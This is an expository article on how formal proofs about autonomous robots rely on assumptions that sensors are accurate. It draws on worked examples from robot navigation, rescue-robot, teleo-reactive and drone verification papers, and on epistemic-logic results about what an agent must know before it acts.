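# Sensor truth as an assumption in formal proofs about autonomous agents

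## Why a proof about an agent needs a premise about its sensors

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that decides for itself what to do and when. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that such an agent behaves correctly, for instance that a warehouse robot never drives into a wall. The proof is about a model, a precise description of the agent's program and the part of the world in which it acts. Because the program learns about the world only through sensors, the model must also describe how sensor readings relate to the facts. This description is a premise of the proof, called the *sensor assumption*. In its strongest form, the assumption is that the sensors are *veridical*, meaning that they report a fact if and only if it holds. Weaker forms allow errors but limit their number, size or probability.

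### World, percept and belief

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) studies a wheeled robot that drives forward along circular arcs among obstacles. In each *cycle* of its control loop, the robot measures its position, its control program picks an acceleration and a curve, and the motors carry out that choice until the next cycle, which starts at most ε seconds later.

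The true positions of the robot and the nearest obstacle are facts about the world. The measured position is a *percept*, a single item of information that the sensing layer passes to the decision program. A *belief* is something the program then treats as true, such as that there is room to accelerate. This robot's program computes the belief from the percept with a line of arithmetic. More complex agent programs store beliefs and use them to choose goals and plans, so a belief can remain after the percept that produced it is gone. A belief can therefore be false because the sensor reading was wrong or because the world has changed since the last correct reading.

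For stationary obstacles, the control program may accelerate only if the distance to the obstacle exceeds

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where v is the current speed, b the braking power and A the maximum acceleration. The term v²/2b is the distance the robot needs to stop from its current speed. The rest covers one full cycle of driving at maximum acceleration, plus the extra braking distance that the added speed costs. Take a robot at 2 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and has a cycle of a tenth of a second. It needs about 1.31 metres.

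Suppose a proof assumes no connection between the sensor's readings and the world. A reading of 1.5 metres to the wall can then occur when the wall is 1.5 metres away or when it is only 1 metre away. The program has only the reading, so it does the same thing in both situations, even though accelerating is safe in the first and causes a collision in the second. Any program that ever lets the robot drive will cause a collision under some arrangement of walls and readings, so only a robot that stays parked could be proved safe.

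A sensor assumption rules out the bad arrangements. Mitsch and colleagues assume that the measured position is within a distance Δp of the true one, and they add Δp to the clearance the program requires, which makes the proof work again. With a Δp of 10 centimetres, the robot in the example may accelerate only if its measured clearance is more than about 1.41 metres.

### Two ways of proving

A model checker explores every state that a model can reach and tests the required property along every possible execution. If an execution violates the property, the checker returns it as a counterexample. This works when the number of states is finite, or when a continuous world can be divided into finitely many regions. The checker branches on the possible sensor inputs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, had their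 checker try every combination of percepts that the agent's program could receive, so their results about its decisions hold whatever the sensors deliver.

Deductive proof derives the property step by step from a logical description of the system. It can handle continuous motion and symbols in place of numbers, so a single proof covers every speed and braking power, but it takes time and skilled people. Mitsch and colleagues used this method with the theorem prover KeYmaera. Their safety theorems have the form F → [α]G, which means that if the program α starts in a state where F holds, then G holds after every possible run of α. For stationary obstacles, the core of the argument is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every cycle preserves. The invariant is that the distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/2b, where v is the robot's speed and b is its braking power, so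 the robot can always stop in time.

### Saying "always" and "eventually"

An agent may run indefinitely, so claims about it need a way to refer to time. Linear temporal logic supplies one. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of moments, here cycles, and adds a few operators to ordinary logic. Let c stand for "the sensor's report is right in this cycle". Then:

- □c, "always c", means that the report is right now and in every later cycle.
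- ◇c, "eventually c", means that it is right in at least one cycle, now or later.
- ◇□c, "eventually always c", means that from some cycle onward every report is right. Equivalently, the sensor is wrong only finitely often.
- □◇c, "infinitely often c", means that however long the agent has run, another correct report is still to come.

The order of □ and ◇ matters, because a sensor that is right in every even cycle and wrong in every odd one satisfies □◇c (it is right infinitely often) but not ◇□c (from some cycle on, it is always right). Even ◇□c sets no limit on when the errors stop, which may be after three cycles or after three billion.

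The same logic separates two sorts of requirement. A *safety property* is a claim that something bad never happens, such as "the robot never hits a wall". A finite stretch of behaviour can refute it, because a collision in cycle 412 settles the matter. A *liveness property* is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as "the robot reaches its waypoint". No finite stretch can refute that, since the robot might still arrive later. (Mitsch and colleagues also use "liveness" for something weaker, that at least one possible run reaches the goal. They prove separately that, given a generous enough deadline, every run reaches the waypoint in time.)

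Sensor errors threaten safety and liveness in different ways. If the sensor fails to report a wall that is there, a *missed detection*, the robot may crash. If it reports a wall that is not there, a *false detection*, the robot brakes. If that happens in every cycle, the robot stays safe but makes no progress. A premise strong enough for a safety proof may therefore be too weak for a liveness proof about the same robot.

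Sensor assumptions are also claims about runs, and they too differ in whether a finite log can refute them. If c means that the current sensor reading is correct, one wrong reading refutes □c (c always holds), but no finite log refutes ◇□c (c eventually holds forever), because every reading after the log ends could be correct.

### If A, then G

One way to avoid a sensor assumption is to claim less. Dennis and colleagues replace the requirement □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". They gloss this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula requires slightly more, that the agent always believes nothing bad happens. A model checker can establish such a claim from the agent's program alone, without a realistic model of the world.

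In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) split correctness into whether an agent chooses rightly given its beliefs and whether those beliefs are accurate. Their method deals with the choices, for two reasons. First, nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can say for certain what an action will bring about. Second, people judge one another in much the same way, and consider someone to have behaved safely if they weighed all the information available and competently made the safest choice, even if the information was wrong.

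That division of labour is reasonable, and it lets an investigator distinguish an agent that knowingly caused harm from one that was misinformed. But a person standing in front of the robot cares whether it hits them, whatever it believed. A proof about the robot's beliefs can establish facts about collisions only with the sensor assumption. Dennis and colleagues add this assumption as an explicit premise, for example when they prove that a simulated rescue robot actually finds a trapped person.

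These proofs use *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which lets verifiers handle a large system piece by piece. Verifiers prove that each component keeps its guarantee G as long as its surroundings satisfy an assumption A, and then combine the results. For an agent, the verifier uses model checking to establish a property φ of the decision program, then writes down a hypothesis ψ about the environment, including the sensors. If φ and ψ together imply a further property ξ, then ξ holds wherever ψ does. This result has the form "if A, then G", with ψ as the assumption and ξ as the guarantee.

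In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then G" is true whenever A is false, whether or not G holds. A claim that is true only because A is false is a *vacuous guarantee*.

### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees*, put the step from theorem to machine into a single relation. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, meaning software coupled to physical machinery. They describe a deployment by four items: the real system w, the environment e that it meets in operation, the model m, and the offline material x that went into the design, such as calibration logs or training data. With Ĝ for the guarantee about the model and G for the guarantee about the real system, the relation reads

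(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G),

where u is the four items taken together and ⊨ means "satisfies". In words: if the model has the proven property, and the assumption holds of this particular deployment, then the real system in its real environment has the corresponding property. The proof supplies only the first conjunct. The second is a matter of fact about one machine in one place, and somebody has to go and find out whether it is true. Li and colleagues require that an assumption be something that could turn out either way, and they exclude formulas such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict.

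For the wheeled robot, A includes the claim that the position sensor is never off by more than Δp. Suppose Δp is 10 centimetres, but one reading is off by 50 and shows 1.5 metres of clearance when the wall is 1 metre away. The program requires only 1.41 metres to accelerate, so the robot speeds up. Even if it brakes fully one cycle later, it needs 1.31 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. The theorem is still true and KeYmaera made no mistake, but the theorem does not apply to this run because the model does not include it. A false assumption does not always lead to a crash. If the wall were 3 metres away, the same bad reading would do no harm because the robot would have enough room to stop, although the proof would still not apply.

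Finding the assumption in a finished theorem takes some care. In the formula that Mitsch and colleagues prove for a robot with an uncertain position, the part to the left of the arrow describes the robot's starting state and requires that Δp not be negative, but it contains nothing about accuracy. The accuracy premise is in a step of the program α that picks an arbitrary measured position and discards the run unless that position is within Δp of the true one, so a reading with a larger error can't be a counterexample.

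In the same model, only the robot's own position is uncertain. The obstacle's position is exact, so the model excludes missed detections. Another model in the paper allows for a limited field of view, but its guarantee is narrower. The robot is responsible only for obstacles it can see, and obstacles outside its view must keep clear of it. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that verification cannot show whether a model is realistic, and that their robot is guaranteed not to collide only "as long as the robot fits to the model". A reader who looked only at the theorem would miss much of this. Dennis and colleagues warn that assumptions buried in a model "may not be explicit to end users, or even to the modellers".

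### How often researchers state the assumption

Li and colleagues also measured how researchers in the field handle assumptions. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which covers methods for checking or enforcing guarantees during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand and gave each one or more tags from a scheme they developed from the papers. They also tried to write every assumption as a formula and recorded which elements of formal language it needed. They coded a sample of 10 to 20% twice to check consistency.

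Safety was the most common guarantee, making up 27% of the guarantee tags. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5% of the assumption tags, or roughly 54 out of 637. Assumptions about the model, such as how it simplifies the system and how closely it matches the real machine, made up 53.8%. Perception assumptions were a smaller share of the premises for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees, though one would expect the opposite if authors stated them where they matter most. Temporal logics together made up 3% of the language elements, so assumptions such as ◇□c, which need temporal operators to express, must be rare in this literature.

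Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate and reliable sensing without saying so. They contrast these with work by Yang and Ozay, whose safety proof explicitly assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing.

The conclusion is plausible, but the 8.5% figure is not enough to support it, because it counts tags rather than papers. A careful author might need one sentence to state the assumptions about sensors and six to state those about the model, so the share for sensing could be low even if every paper stated all its assumptions. The pattern for safety guarantees is better evidence, though Li and colleagues caution that their counts are descriptive and that small cells can mislead. They also note that their fixed search terms, and the requirement that a paper contain an explicit guarantee, probably gave them too many papers on modelling and verification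 and too few on perception and deployment. They add that their broad tag for abstraction may have included assumptions that were really about sensors, and that authors short of space may leave out conditions that the engineers of a deployed system do check.

### The forms of the assumption

A sensor assumption can take several forms. One is that the sensors are always right, □c. Another is that they are wrong only finitely often, ◇□c, with no limit on how many errors occur or when the last one comes. An *error bound*, such as Δp, keeps every reading within a stated distance of the true value, while a *window bound*, such as Yang and Ozay's, limits how many readings may be wrong or missing in any stretch of consecutive cycles. The assumption can also be that errors are improbable.

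The safety proof by Mitsch and colleagues has to cover every reading inside the interval, however unlikely, and it makes no use of how errors are distributed. Many real sensors, however, are specified to keep their error below some figure only most of the time. An engineer can use that figure as Δp, but Mitsch and colleagues point out that safety then holds only with some probability and is no longer guaranteed.

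## How the assumption is written into a proof about an agent program

An error bound such as Δp suits a program that calculates with distances. Many agent programs work with symbols instead, choosing a plan according to whether the robot sees a human or whether a bottle is near. Such reports are either right or wrong, so the natural premise is the strongest one, □c, where the formula c ties the program's beliefs to facts about the world.

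### A robot that searches for a survivor

The rescue robot of Dennis and colleagues searches the site of a collapsed building, which they model as a grid of squares with one human somewhere on it. The robot's sensor detects the human only from the same square. The program is in Gwendolen, a language for agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The robot's goal is to reach a state in which it may leave, and its plans amount to the following:

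- If the robot is not in any square yet, it goes to an unchecked one.
- If it does not believe that it sees a human in its current square, it marks the square as empty and goes to another unchecked square, if any is left.
- If it believes that it sees a human, it records that it has found the human and sends the position to a second robot, which lifts rubble.
- If it believes that every square is empty, it may leave.

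The belief that a human is present can come only from the sensor, because the robot has no rule for inferring it. If the sensor reports nothing, the robot marks the square as empty and never returns to it, so one missed detection is enough to lose the human. The program, not a sensor, supplies the robot's belief about its own position. It adds "I am in square (1, 2)" to the robot's beliefs and then commands the motors to go there.

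Dennis and colleagues ran this program in a model checker. Each time the robot asked for percepts, the checker supplied either "human" or nothing, and it followed both possibilities. They verified that, whatever the sensor delivers,

□¬B human ⇒ ◇B at(x, y), for every square (x, y).

The formula above means that if the robot never believes it sees the human, then for each square it eventually believes it is in that square. The checker's language cannot express "for every square", so the paper writes out all nine squares of a 3 by 3 grid. A misplaced bracket in the printed version puts □ in front of the whole implication, which would require the robot to go on to visit all nine squares whenever it does not currently see a human. The program does not do that, since it stops searching once it sees someone. The paper's explanation in words and its later proof both match the formula above.

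This result is only about beliefs. Because the program records each new position before the motors move, the property would hold just as well for a robot whose wheels had come off. To reach a conclusion about the human, Dennis and colleagues add three premises:

- *correct_sensors*: the robot believes that it sees a human if and only if the two of them share a square.
- *correct_movement*: the robot believes that it is in a given square if and only if it is in that square.
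- *A stationary human*: there is a square in which the human always is.

The theorem is that if all three hold at every moment, then ◇found_human holds, where found_human means that the robot and the human are in the same square and the robot believes that it sees the human. The Logics Workbench, an online theorem prover, proved it for the 3 by 3 grid. The proof is also short enough to do by hand.

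Suppose the robot believes at some moment that it sees the human. By correct_sensors, the two are in the same square, so the robot has found the human. This step uses the half of the "if and only if" that goes from belief to fact, which rules out false detections.

Now suppose that the robot never believes that it sees the human. The model-checked property implies that it eventually believes that it is in the human's square. By correct_movement, it really is there, and so is the human, who never moves. The right-to-left direction of correct_sensors, which goes from fact to belief and so excludes missed detections, then implies that the robot believes that it sees the human. This contradicts the supposition.

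Each half of the assumption yields a separate theorem. If there are no false detections, the robot never believes that it sees a human who is not there, which is a safety property. If there are no missed detections and the other two premises hold, the robot eventually believes that it sees the human, which is a liveness property. That belief may still be false, because a false detection in an earlier square can end the search. For the wheeled robot near a wall, missed detections threatened safety and false ones threatened progress. The reverse is true for the rescue robot, so whether a type of sensor error is dangerous or merely inconvenient depends on which property it threatens.

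The proof uses only one direction of correct_movement, that if the robot believes it is in a square, then it is in that square. The proof also assumes that the human stays put. Dennis and colleagues point out that the proof fails without this second assumption, because the robot and the human might never be in the same square at the same time.

### Percepts that cannot be false

The premise correct_sensors connects the robot's belief directly to the world and leaves out the percept in between. The checker's language has a symbol for percepts, P(f), but by definition P(f) is true only if f is a percept that holds in the environment. A verifier therefore cannot use P to describe a false percept, such as a sensor reporting a human who is not there. This causes no problem inside the model checker, where the environment consists only of the percepts it supplies, but reading P(human) as a fact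 about a real building would be a mistake. The language also has no symbols for plain facts, such as the human's position, so the model checker cannot express the theorem about the human.

The robot that lifts rubble needs a different premise about perception. In one version of its program, it keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. The model checker cannot establish that this robot ever believes the human is free, because in some runs the report never comes. Dennis and colleagues therefore assume

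□(I free ⇒ ◇B clear),

where I means "intends": whenever the robot intends to free the human, it eventually believes that the rubble is clear. From this they derive that a message from the searching robot eventually leads the lifting robot to believe that the human is free.

That line assumes that lifting works, that the rubble runs out and that the sensor registers the result. It does not require the sensor's report to be true. A sensor that reports "clear" too early satisfies the premise, and the conclusion still follows because it, too, is only about what the robot believes.

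### Proving only what the robot believes

Dennis and colleagues replace □¬bad with □B¬bad, mainly to verify that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They treat liveness the same way, replacing ◇good with ◇B good.

The change removes the need for a realistic model of the world. It also lets the checker run the actual program instead of a simplified version and examine each robot in a team separately. The result is also relevant to whether software that replaces a pilot or operator would make the same decisions as a human, given the same sensor information.

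The verifier gives up any claim about external effects, and a program can also satisfy a belief property through ignorance. An agent that starts out believing that nothing bad will happen, and never revises this belief, satisfies □B¬bad in every run. A rescue robot that records "found" as its first act satisfies ◇B found. Nobody would write such a program on purpose, but the rescue robot records its position belief before it moves, which is a mild case of the same problem. A verifier can guard against this with extra properties that tie beliefs to percepts. For example, □(P(f) ⇒ ◇B f) requires the program to eventually believe whatever the sensors report.

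Checking a program against arbitrary percepts also takes computing time. Dennis gives an example in a later paper of her own, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*. A cruise control can receive four percepts: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car has reached its speed limit, that the driver is braking and that the driver is accelerating. Any subset of the four is a possible input, so the search splits sixteen ways each time the car acts. Dennis then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. If both rules apply within each set of percepts, ten subsets remain. Verifying one property took about 8 minutes and 1,677 states with these restrictions, and 32 minutes and 4,906 states without them.

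The restrictions can also hide a fault. In the original program, the cruise control could override a driver who tried to accelerate unsafely. When Dennis removed the override, the program no longer satisfied the property under arbitrary percepts but still did under the restricted ones. The proof now depended on the assumption that drivers would not accelerate unsafely, which plenty of drivers would violate. Dennis therefore pairs the restricted model with a monitor that checks the assumption while the program runs.

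### A robot that looks for a bottle

The premises about the rescue robot mix several things together. Clark, Dongol and Robinson (2019), in *Temporal Logic Semantics for Teleo-Reactive Robotic Agent Programs*, separate them, so that a reader can see which ones concern the sensors. Their robot looks for a bottle on a table and drives up to it. Its program is a list of rules in order of priority:

1. If a bottle is in view and close, do nothing.
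2. If a bottle is in view and near, approach until it is close.
3. If a bottle is in view and far away, approach faster until it is near.
4. Otherwise, turn right on the spot.

The program is *teleo-reactive*, meaning that after each new batch of percepts it checks its rules from the top and carries out the first one whose condition follows from its beliefs. The programmer arranges the rules so that each one normally brings about the condition of an earlier rule. Clark and colleagues prove this for rule 4 by showing that turning eventually makes the robot see a bottle.

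They write many of their premises with the symbol ⊢. In a sensor assertion, E ⊢ P means that if E is true of the world that the robot is sensing, then P is true of its beliefs. In an action assertion, the program's belief that it is carrying out an action stands on the left, and the physical effect stands on the right. The proof about rule 4 uses these premises:

- *Action*: if the program is executing "turn right at speed x", the robot rotates at speed x. If it is not executing any "move", the robot's forward speed is 0.
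- *Physics*: if the robot keeps rotating at speed 0.5, without moving forward, for as long as no bottle is in front of it, then a bottle will eventually be in front of it.
- *Sensors*: bottle_in_front ⊢ B see(bottle), and ¬bottle_in_front ⊢ ¬B see(bottle).
- *System*: nothing changes the robot's speed between one cycle and the next.

Together, the two sensor assertions serve the same purpose as correct_sensors: one excludes missed detections and the other excludes false ones. Clark and colleagues describe each cycle by a triple (ε, β, ε′), where ε is the state of the world during sensing, β is the resulting set of beliefs and ε′ is the state of the world after the action. A sequence of triples counts as a run only if every triple satisfies all the sensor and action assertions. The proof therefore doesn't cover runs with sensor errors, just as the model of Mitsch and colleagues excludes runs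 in which the position error exceeds Δp.

The proof starts from a cycle by which the robot has not yet seen a bottle. Only rule 4 applies, so the program commands a turn but no forward movement, and by the action premises the robot turns without moving forward. If a bottle is in front of the robot in some later cycle, then by the assertion against missed detections the robot believes that it sees one, and an earlier rule applies instead. If no bottle is ever in front of the robot, then by the assertion against false detections it never believes that it sees one. It therefore keeps turning forever, so by the physics premise a bottle must eventually be in front of it, which contradicts the supposition that none ever is.

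This argument uses both sensor assertions, but it can be made without the one against false detections. Suppose instead that the robot never *believes* that it sees a bottle. It then turns forever and eventually has a bottle in front of it. By the assertion against missed detections, it then believes that it sees one, which is a contradiction. Excluding missed detections is therefore enough to prove that the robot will eventually believe that it sees a bottle, and an earlier rule needs only that belief to fire. Excluding false detections also proves that the bottle is real. The two halves of correct_sensors had the same two roles.

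The proof does not cover the whole task. The sensor assertions require the robot to believe that it sees a bottle at *some* distance and in *some* direction, but do not require the distance or direction to be right. Rules 1 to 3 depend on the distance, so a proof that the robot reaches the bottle would need further sensor assertions, which Clark and colleagues do not supply. The proof also depends heavily on the physics premise. If the table is empty, this premise requires someone to put a bottle there eventually, and it rules out someone always keeping the bottle behind the robot. It serves the same purpose as the assumption that the human stays still in the rescue robot example.

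Separate premises are easier to revise. If the wheels slip, an engineer can weaken the action premise so that the rotation speed need only be within 10% of the commanded value, without changing the sensor assertions. The physics premise would also have to change, because it applies only to a speed of exactly 0.5.

In *Reasoning about Goal-Directed Real-Time Teleo-Reactive Programs*, Dongol, Hayes and Robinson (2014) found most of their premises while proving properties of a robot that moves cans from a table to a depot. They left the conditions on the environment open, used a program to generate what they had to prove about each action, and then added the conditions that each proof needed. For the action of turning to look for a can, they first considered requiring that some can always stay where it is, but this was too strong because the table might be empty. A weaker version would still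 have ruled out the robot carrying off the last can. They settled on the condition that if there is a can on the table and the robot sees none, at least one can stays where it is.

Dongol and colleagues assumed at the outset that the robot's sensors are accurate. They wrote this assumption as seven equations between conditions in the program, such as "I see a can", and facts about the world. They weakened the condition on the cans but never tried to weaken the sensor assumption, so their proof does not show how accurate the robot's sensors need to be.

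### Readings from different instants

Dongol and colleagues explain that their sensor premise means sensor values are accurate and change without delay. The second part comes from Nils Nilsson's definition of teleo-reactive programs. In *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), he describes them as continuously responsive to the environment and contrasts them with systems that sample it at intervals, which a computer running such a program has to do.

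Dongol and Hayes (2011), in *Approximating Idealised Real-Time Specifications Using Time Bands*, study how sampling affects these programs. Reading several sensors takes time, so the computer may read each one at a different moment. The combined readings can then describe a state that never existed, even if each reading was correct when taken.

Suppose a robot has one sensor for the area on its left and another for the area on its right, and a person is always in one of the two areas. The robot reads the right-hand sensor while the person is on the left and gets "clear". The person then crosses to the right, and the robot reads the left-hand sensor and gets "clear" again. Both sensors were veridical, but the robot now believes that nobody is there, which amounts to a missed detection.

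Dongol and Hayes call a combination of values an *apparent state* if each variable had its value at some moment during the sampling interval, though not necessarily the same moment. In the example, the world passes through two states, "person on the left" and "person on the right", but there are four apparent states, including "both" and "neither". They call a condition *definitely* true over an interval if it holds in every apparent state, and *possibly* true if it holds in at least one. "Somebody is on the left or on the right" is true throughout the interval but not definitely true, because it is false in the apparent state "neither".

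Every real state is also an apparent state, so a condition that is definitely true is also true throughout the interval. Dongol and Hayes use a lemma showing that the converse holds if at most one variable in the condition changes during the interval. This kind of error therefore cannot affect a condition that depends on a single changing quantity.

Such a reading can still be out of date. Dongol and Hayes consider a mine pump that must not run when the methane level is at or above a critical value C. They first prove the controller safe assuming that it evaluates the methane level continuously and that the pump reacts instantly. They then introduce a bound on how much the level can change during one sampling interval. If the level is below C minus this bound at any moment in the interval, it is below C throughout. A controller can therefore compare its readings with this lower threshold,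 much as the wheeled robot adds Δp to its clearance. This treats the delay as a bounded error in the reading. The bound does not cover the time the pump needs to stop.

Proofs of progress are harder to repair. Dongol and colleagues report that their early attempts to combine them with sampling ran into difficulties because the observed and actual states differ. They leave the problem to future work.

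The proofs about the bottle robot and the rescue robot both rely on this timing premise without listing it. Clark and colleagues assume that each batch of percepts gives a comprehensive view of the robot and its surroundings, and their triple (ε, β, ε′) allows only one sensed state of the world per set of beliefs. Their design replaces all the percepts in one step, which prevents the program from acting on a half-finished update, but the readings may still have been taken at different times.

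In the rescue robot's theorem, correct_sensors must hold at every moment. But the robot polls its sensor at intervals, so when it enters the human's square it does not yet believe that it sees the human, and the premise is false until the next poll. If the premise is taken literally, a real robot would violate it in nearly every successful rescue. The premise correct_movement has a similar problem, because the robot believes it is in the new square before it sets off. Both premises make sense if the model treats moving, arriving and sensing as a single step. In that case, the real robot's program must poll the sensor after the robot arrives and before marking the square as empty.

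### From numbers to symbols

Physical sensors deliver readings that must be translated into symbols such as "near" or "human". Dennis and colleagues also verified satellite software in which the control system works with values such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, the decision program works with symbols such as "a thruster is broken", and a separate component translates between them. A premise about symbols therefore covers both the sensor and the translation.

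Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, move the assumption one step closer to the sensor. They describe a robot as a chain of components. Perception algorithms turn raw data into numbers and events, such as the distance to a landing site or an operator's command. A discretiser, which they call a "monitor", turns these into symbols, and the decision program acts on the symbols. They treat the perception algorithms as black boxes, but a discretiser is a small finite-state machine, so a model checker can examine it together with the decision program. The assumptions can then be about the numbers and events that enter the discretiser.

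The example is a drone that inspects pylons. Its decision program uses 16 symbolic variables, which the discretisers compute from 11 inputs. One variable describes the battery as "ok", "low" or "critical", depending on two thresholds. Suppose the gauge is never off by more than 2 percentage points and "low" begins below 30%. If the true charge is 33%, the symbol is certainly "ok". If it is 31%, the gauge may show 29%, and the symbol is then wrong. An error bound on a number therefore guarantees a correct symbol only when the true value is far enough from every threshold, so a premise like correct_sensors does not follow from an error bound alone.

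A discretiser that stores state can make an error last. The drone's symbol for "the operator wants manual control" switches on with one event and off with another. If the "off" event is lost, the symbol stays wrong until another "off" event arrives or the operator asks for manual control again, even if every other input is correct. Another input reports whether the drone's obstacle detection is working. A proof that relies on this report needs assumptions about both the component that produces it and the obstacle sensors.

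Dinh and Holvoet verified, among other things, that the drone lands only at its landing site and that it eventually visits all three inspection points. They checked two versions of the model. One used real numbers for quantities such as distance. For this version, the checker searches only for counterexamples up to a certain length, so it can miss longer ones. The other used whole numbers within a limited range, which makes a complete check possible but describes the world more coarsely. Each check took a few seconds. The counterexamples revealed failures they had not thought of and helped them find the assumptions they needed.

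One of those assumptions is that from some cycle onward nothing blocks the drone. As printed, the formula requires that from some cycle onward the drone is always flying to a point, has points left to visit *and* gets closer to its current point. The drone would then have to approach one point forever without reaching it. No run can do this in the whole-number version, because a whole-number distance cannot keep shrinking forever. If no run satisfies an assumption, every guarantee that depends on it is vacuous. Dinh and Holvoet presumably meant that *if* the drone is flying to a point and has points left, it gets closer. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, but a model checker would report success for the impossible version too. A verifier can catch such mistakes by using the checker to test whether any run satisfies all the assumptions together.

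The model counts an inspection point as visited when the distance to it is exactly 0. A distance calculated from a real position estimate would almost never be exactly 0, so working software needs a tolerance. "Visited" then means that the drone's estimated position is within that tolerance of the point. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the perception algorithms, which the proof does not cover.

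## What an agent must know before it may act

The proofs about the rescue robot and the bottle robot start with a finished program and give premises under which it is correct. One can also start with a requirement, such as that a robot drives only when its path is clear, and ask what information any program needs to meet it. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of networks in which each computer sees only its own memory and messages, answer this question with a precise definition of knowledge.

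### Truth in every indistinguishable situation

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) describes a system by the set R of all its possible runs. At each moment of a run, every agent has a *local state*, the information it can use to choose its next action. This may be only its latest sensor reading or everything it has observed. Two moments, in the same run or in different ones, are *indistinguishable* to an agent if its local state is the same in both. The agent *knows* a fact φ at some moment, written Kφ, if φ is true at every moment in R that is indistinguishable from that one.

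An agent knows φ when φ holds at every moment that looks the same to the agent as the actual one. The actual moment is itself one of these, so whatever the agent knows is true. The beliefs that a program stores are not guaranteed to be true.

An agent can know something in this sense without computing or storing anything. Moses applies the definition even to the switch of a bedside lamp. A switch in the "off" position knows that the lamp is dark. But if R includes runs in which the bulb has burnt out or some other part has failed, a switch in the "on" position does not know that the lamp is lit. The same switch therefore knows more if the modeller leaves those runs out of R.

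An assumption about a sensor also excludes runs from the set R. If the sensor's reports are true in every run in R, a robot that has just received the report "clear" knows that the path is clear. If R includes a run in which the robot has the same local state but the sensor has missed an obstacle, the robot does not know that.

The argument that knowledge is always true assumes that the actual run is in R. When the wheeled robot, which has an error bound of 10 centimetres, measures a clearance of 1.5 metres, it knows that it has at least 1.4 metres. In the earlier example of a faulty reading, the wall was really 1 metre away, so the actual run is outside R. The robot still "knows", by the model's definition, that it has at least 1.4 metres, but this is false.

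### The Knowledge of Preconditions theorem

Moses uses this definition to connect knowledge with action. A fact ψ is a *necessary condition* for an action α if ψ is true whenever the agent performs α in any run of R. The action is *conscious* if the agent's local state alone determines whether the agent performs it, as it does for a deterministic program that acts in every cycle. The Knowledge of Preconditions theorem is:

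If α is a conscious action and ψ is a necessary condition for α, then Kψ is also a necessary condition for α.

To prove it, suppose the agent performs α at some moment without knowing ψ. By the definition of knowledge, R contains an indistinguishable moment at which ψ is false. The agent has the same local state there, and this state determines whether it performs α, so it performs α there too. But then ψ is not a necessary condition for α, which contradicts the premise.

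Moses illustrates the theorem with a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When the machine cannot reach the bank, it turns Alice away, even though she has more than enough money. The specification mentions only her balance, but to meet the specification, the machine must also know her balance before it pays.

The theorem can fail for actions that are not conscious. Suppose a controller commands a lift door to open, and a mechanical latch keeps the door shut unless the lift is there. The door never opens onto an empty shaft, although the controller may not know where the lift is. Opening the door is not a conscious action here, because it depends on the latch as well as the controller's local state. An engineer who cannot give a controller the knowledge it needs can sometimes add a latch instead.

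The theorem also explains why, without a sensor assumption, only a parked robot could be proved safe. If every local state the robot can be in also occurs in some run while the path is blocked, the robot never knows that the path is clear, so it may never drive. Even a very good sensor may not help, because knowledge depends on whether an error is possible, not on how often it happens. If R allows the sensor to miss obstacles in any cycle and any number of times, a "clear" reading never gives the robot knowledge, even if a miss happens only once in a million readings.

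A limit on the number of failures can restore the knowledge. Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022), in *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*, study networks in which at most f computers crash. Suppose a computer sends a message unless a certain fact holds. If no message arrives, the recipient knows only that the fact held or the computer had crashed. If more than f computers follow this rule and all are silent, at least one is working, so the recipient knows the fact held. The same reasoning applies to obstacle detectors that can fail only by going silent. If at most two can fail, a robot can know from three silent detectors that the path was clear, but not from two.

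Not acting is a safe default only for some machines. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) describes two robots that approach each other along a line. Robot A is supposed to halt once it knows it has reached position 2. If A is blind, it never knows this and never halts, so it may hit robot B even if B stands still. Similarly, no program is safe for an aircraft in flight if both turning and flying straight on require knowledge that it lacks.

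### A robot that must stop in the right place

A standard example shows how the size of the sensor error affects what a robot can know. In the version that Gammie (2025) uses in *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments*, a robot starts at position 0 on a line of whole numbers. At each step, the environment either pushes it one position to the right or leaves it in place. Its sensor reports its position with an error of at most 1. The robot's only action is to halt, and its goal is to stop at 2, 3 or 4.

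Suppose that the robot has no memory and considers only its current reading:

| Reading | Possible positions | Does the robot know that it is in the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | No |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | No, it may be at 1 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | No, it may be at 5 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | No |

On this evidence alone, the robot may halt only when the reading is 3. If the error grows to 2, a reading of 3 is compatible with every position from 1 to 5, and every other reading is also compatible with some position outside the goal, so the robot never knows that it is in the goal.

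Gammie's program halts the robot on any reading of 3 or more. The program is correct because it limits where the robot can be. At position 4, the sensor can show only 3, 4 or 5, and the robot halts on all three, so it never reaches position 5. A reading of 4 therefore means that the robot is at position 3 or 4.

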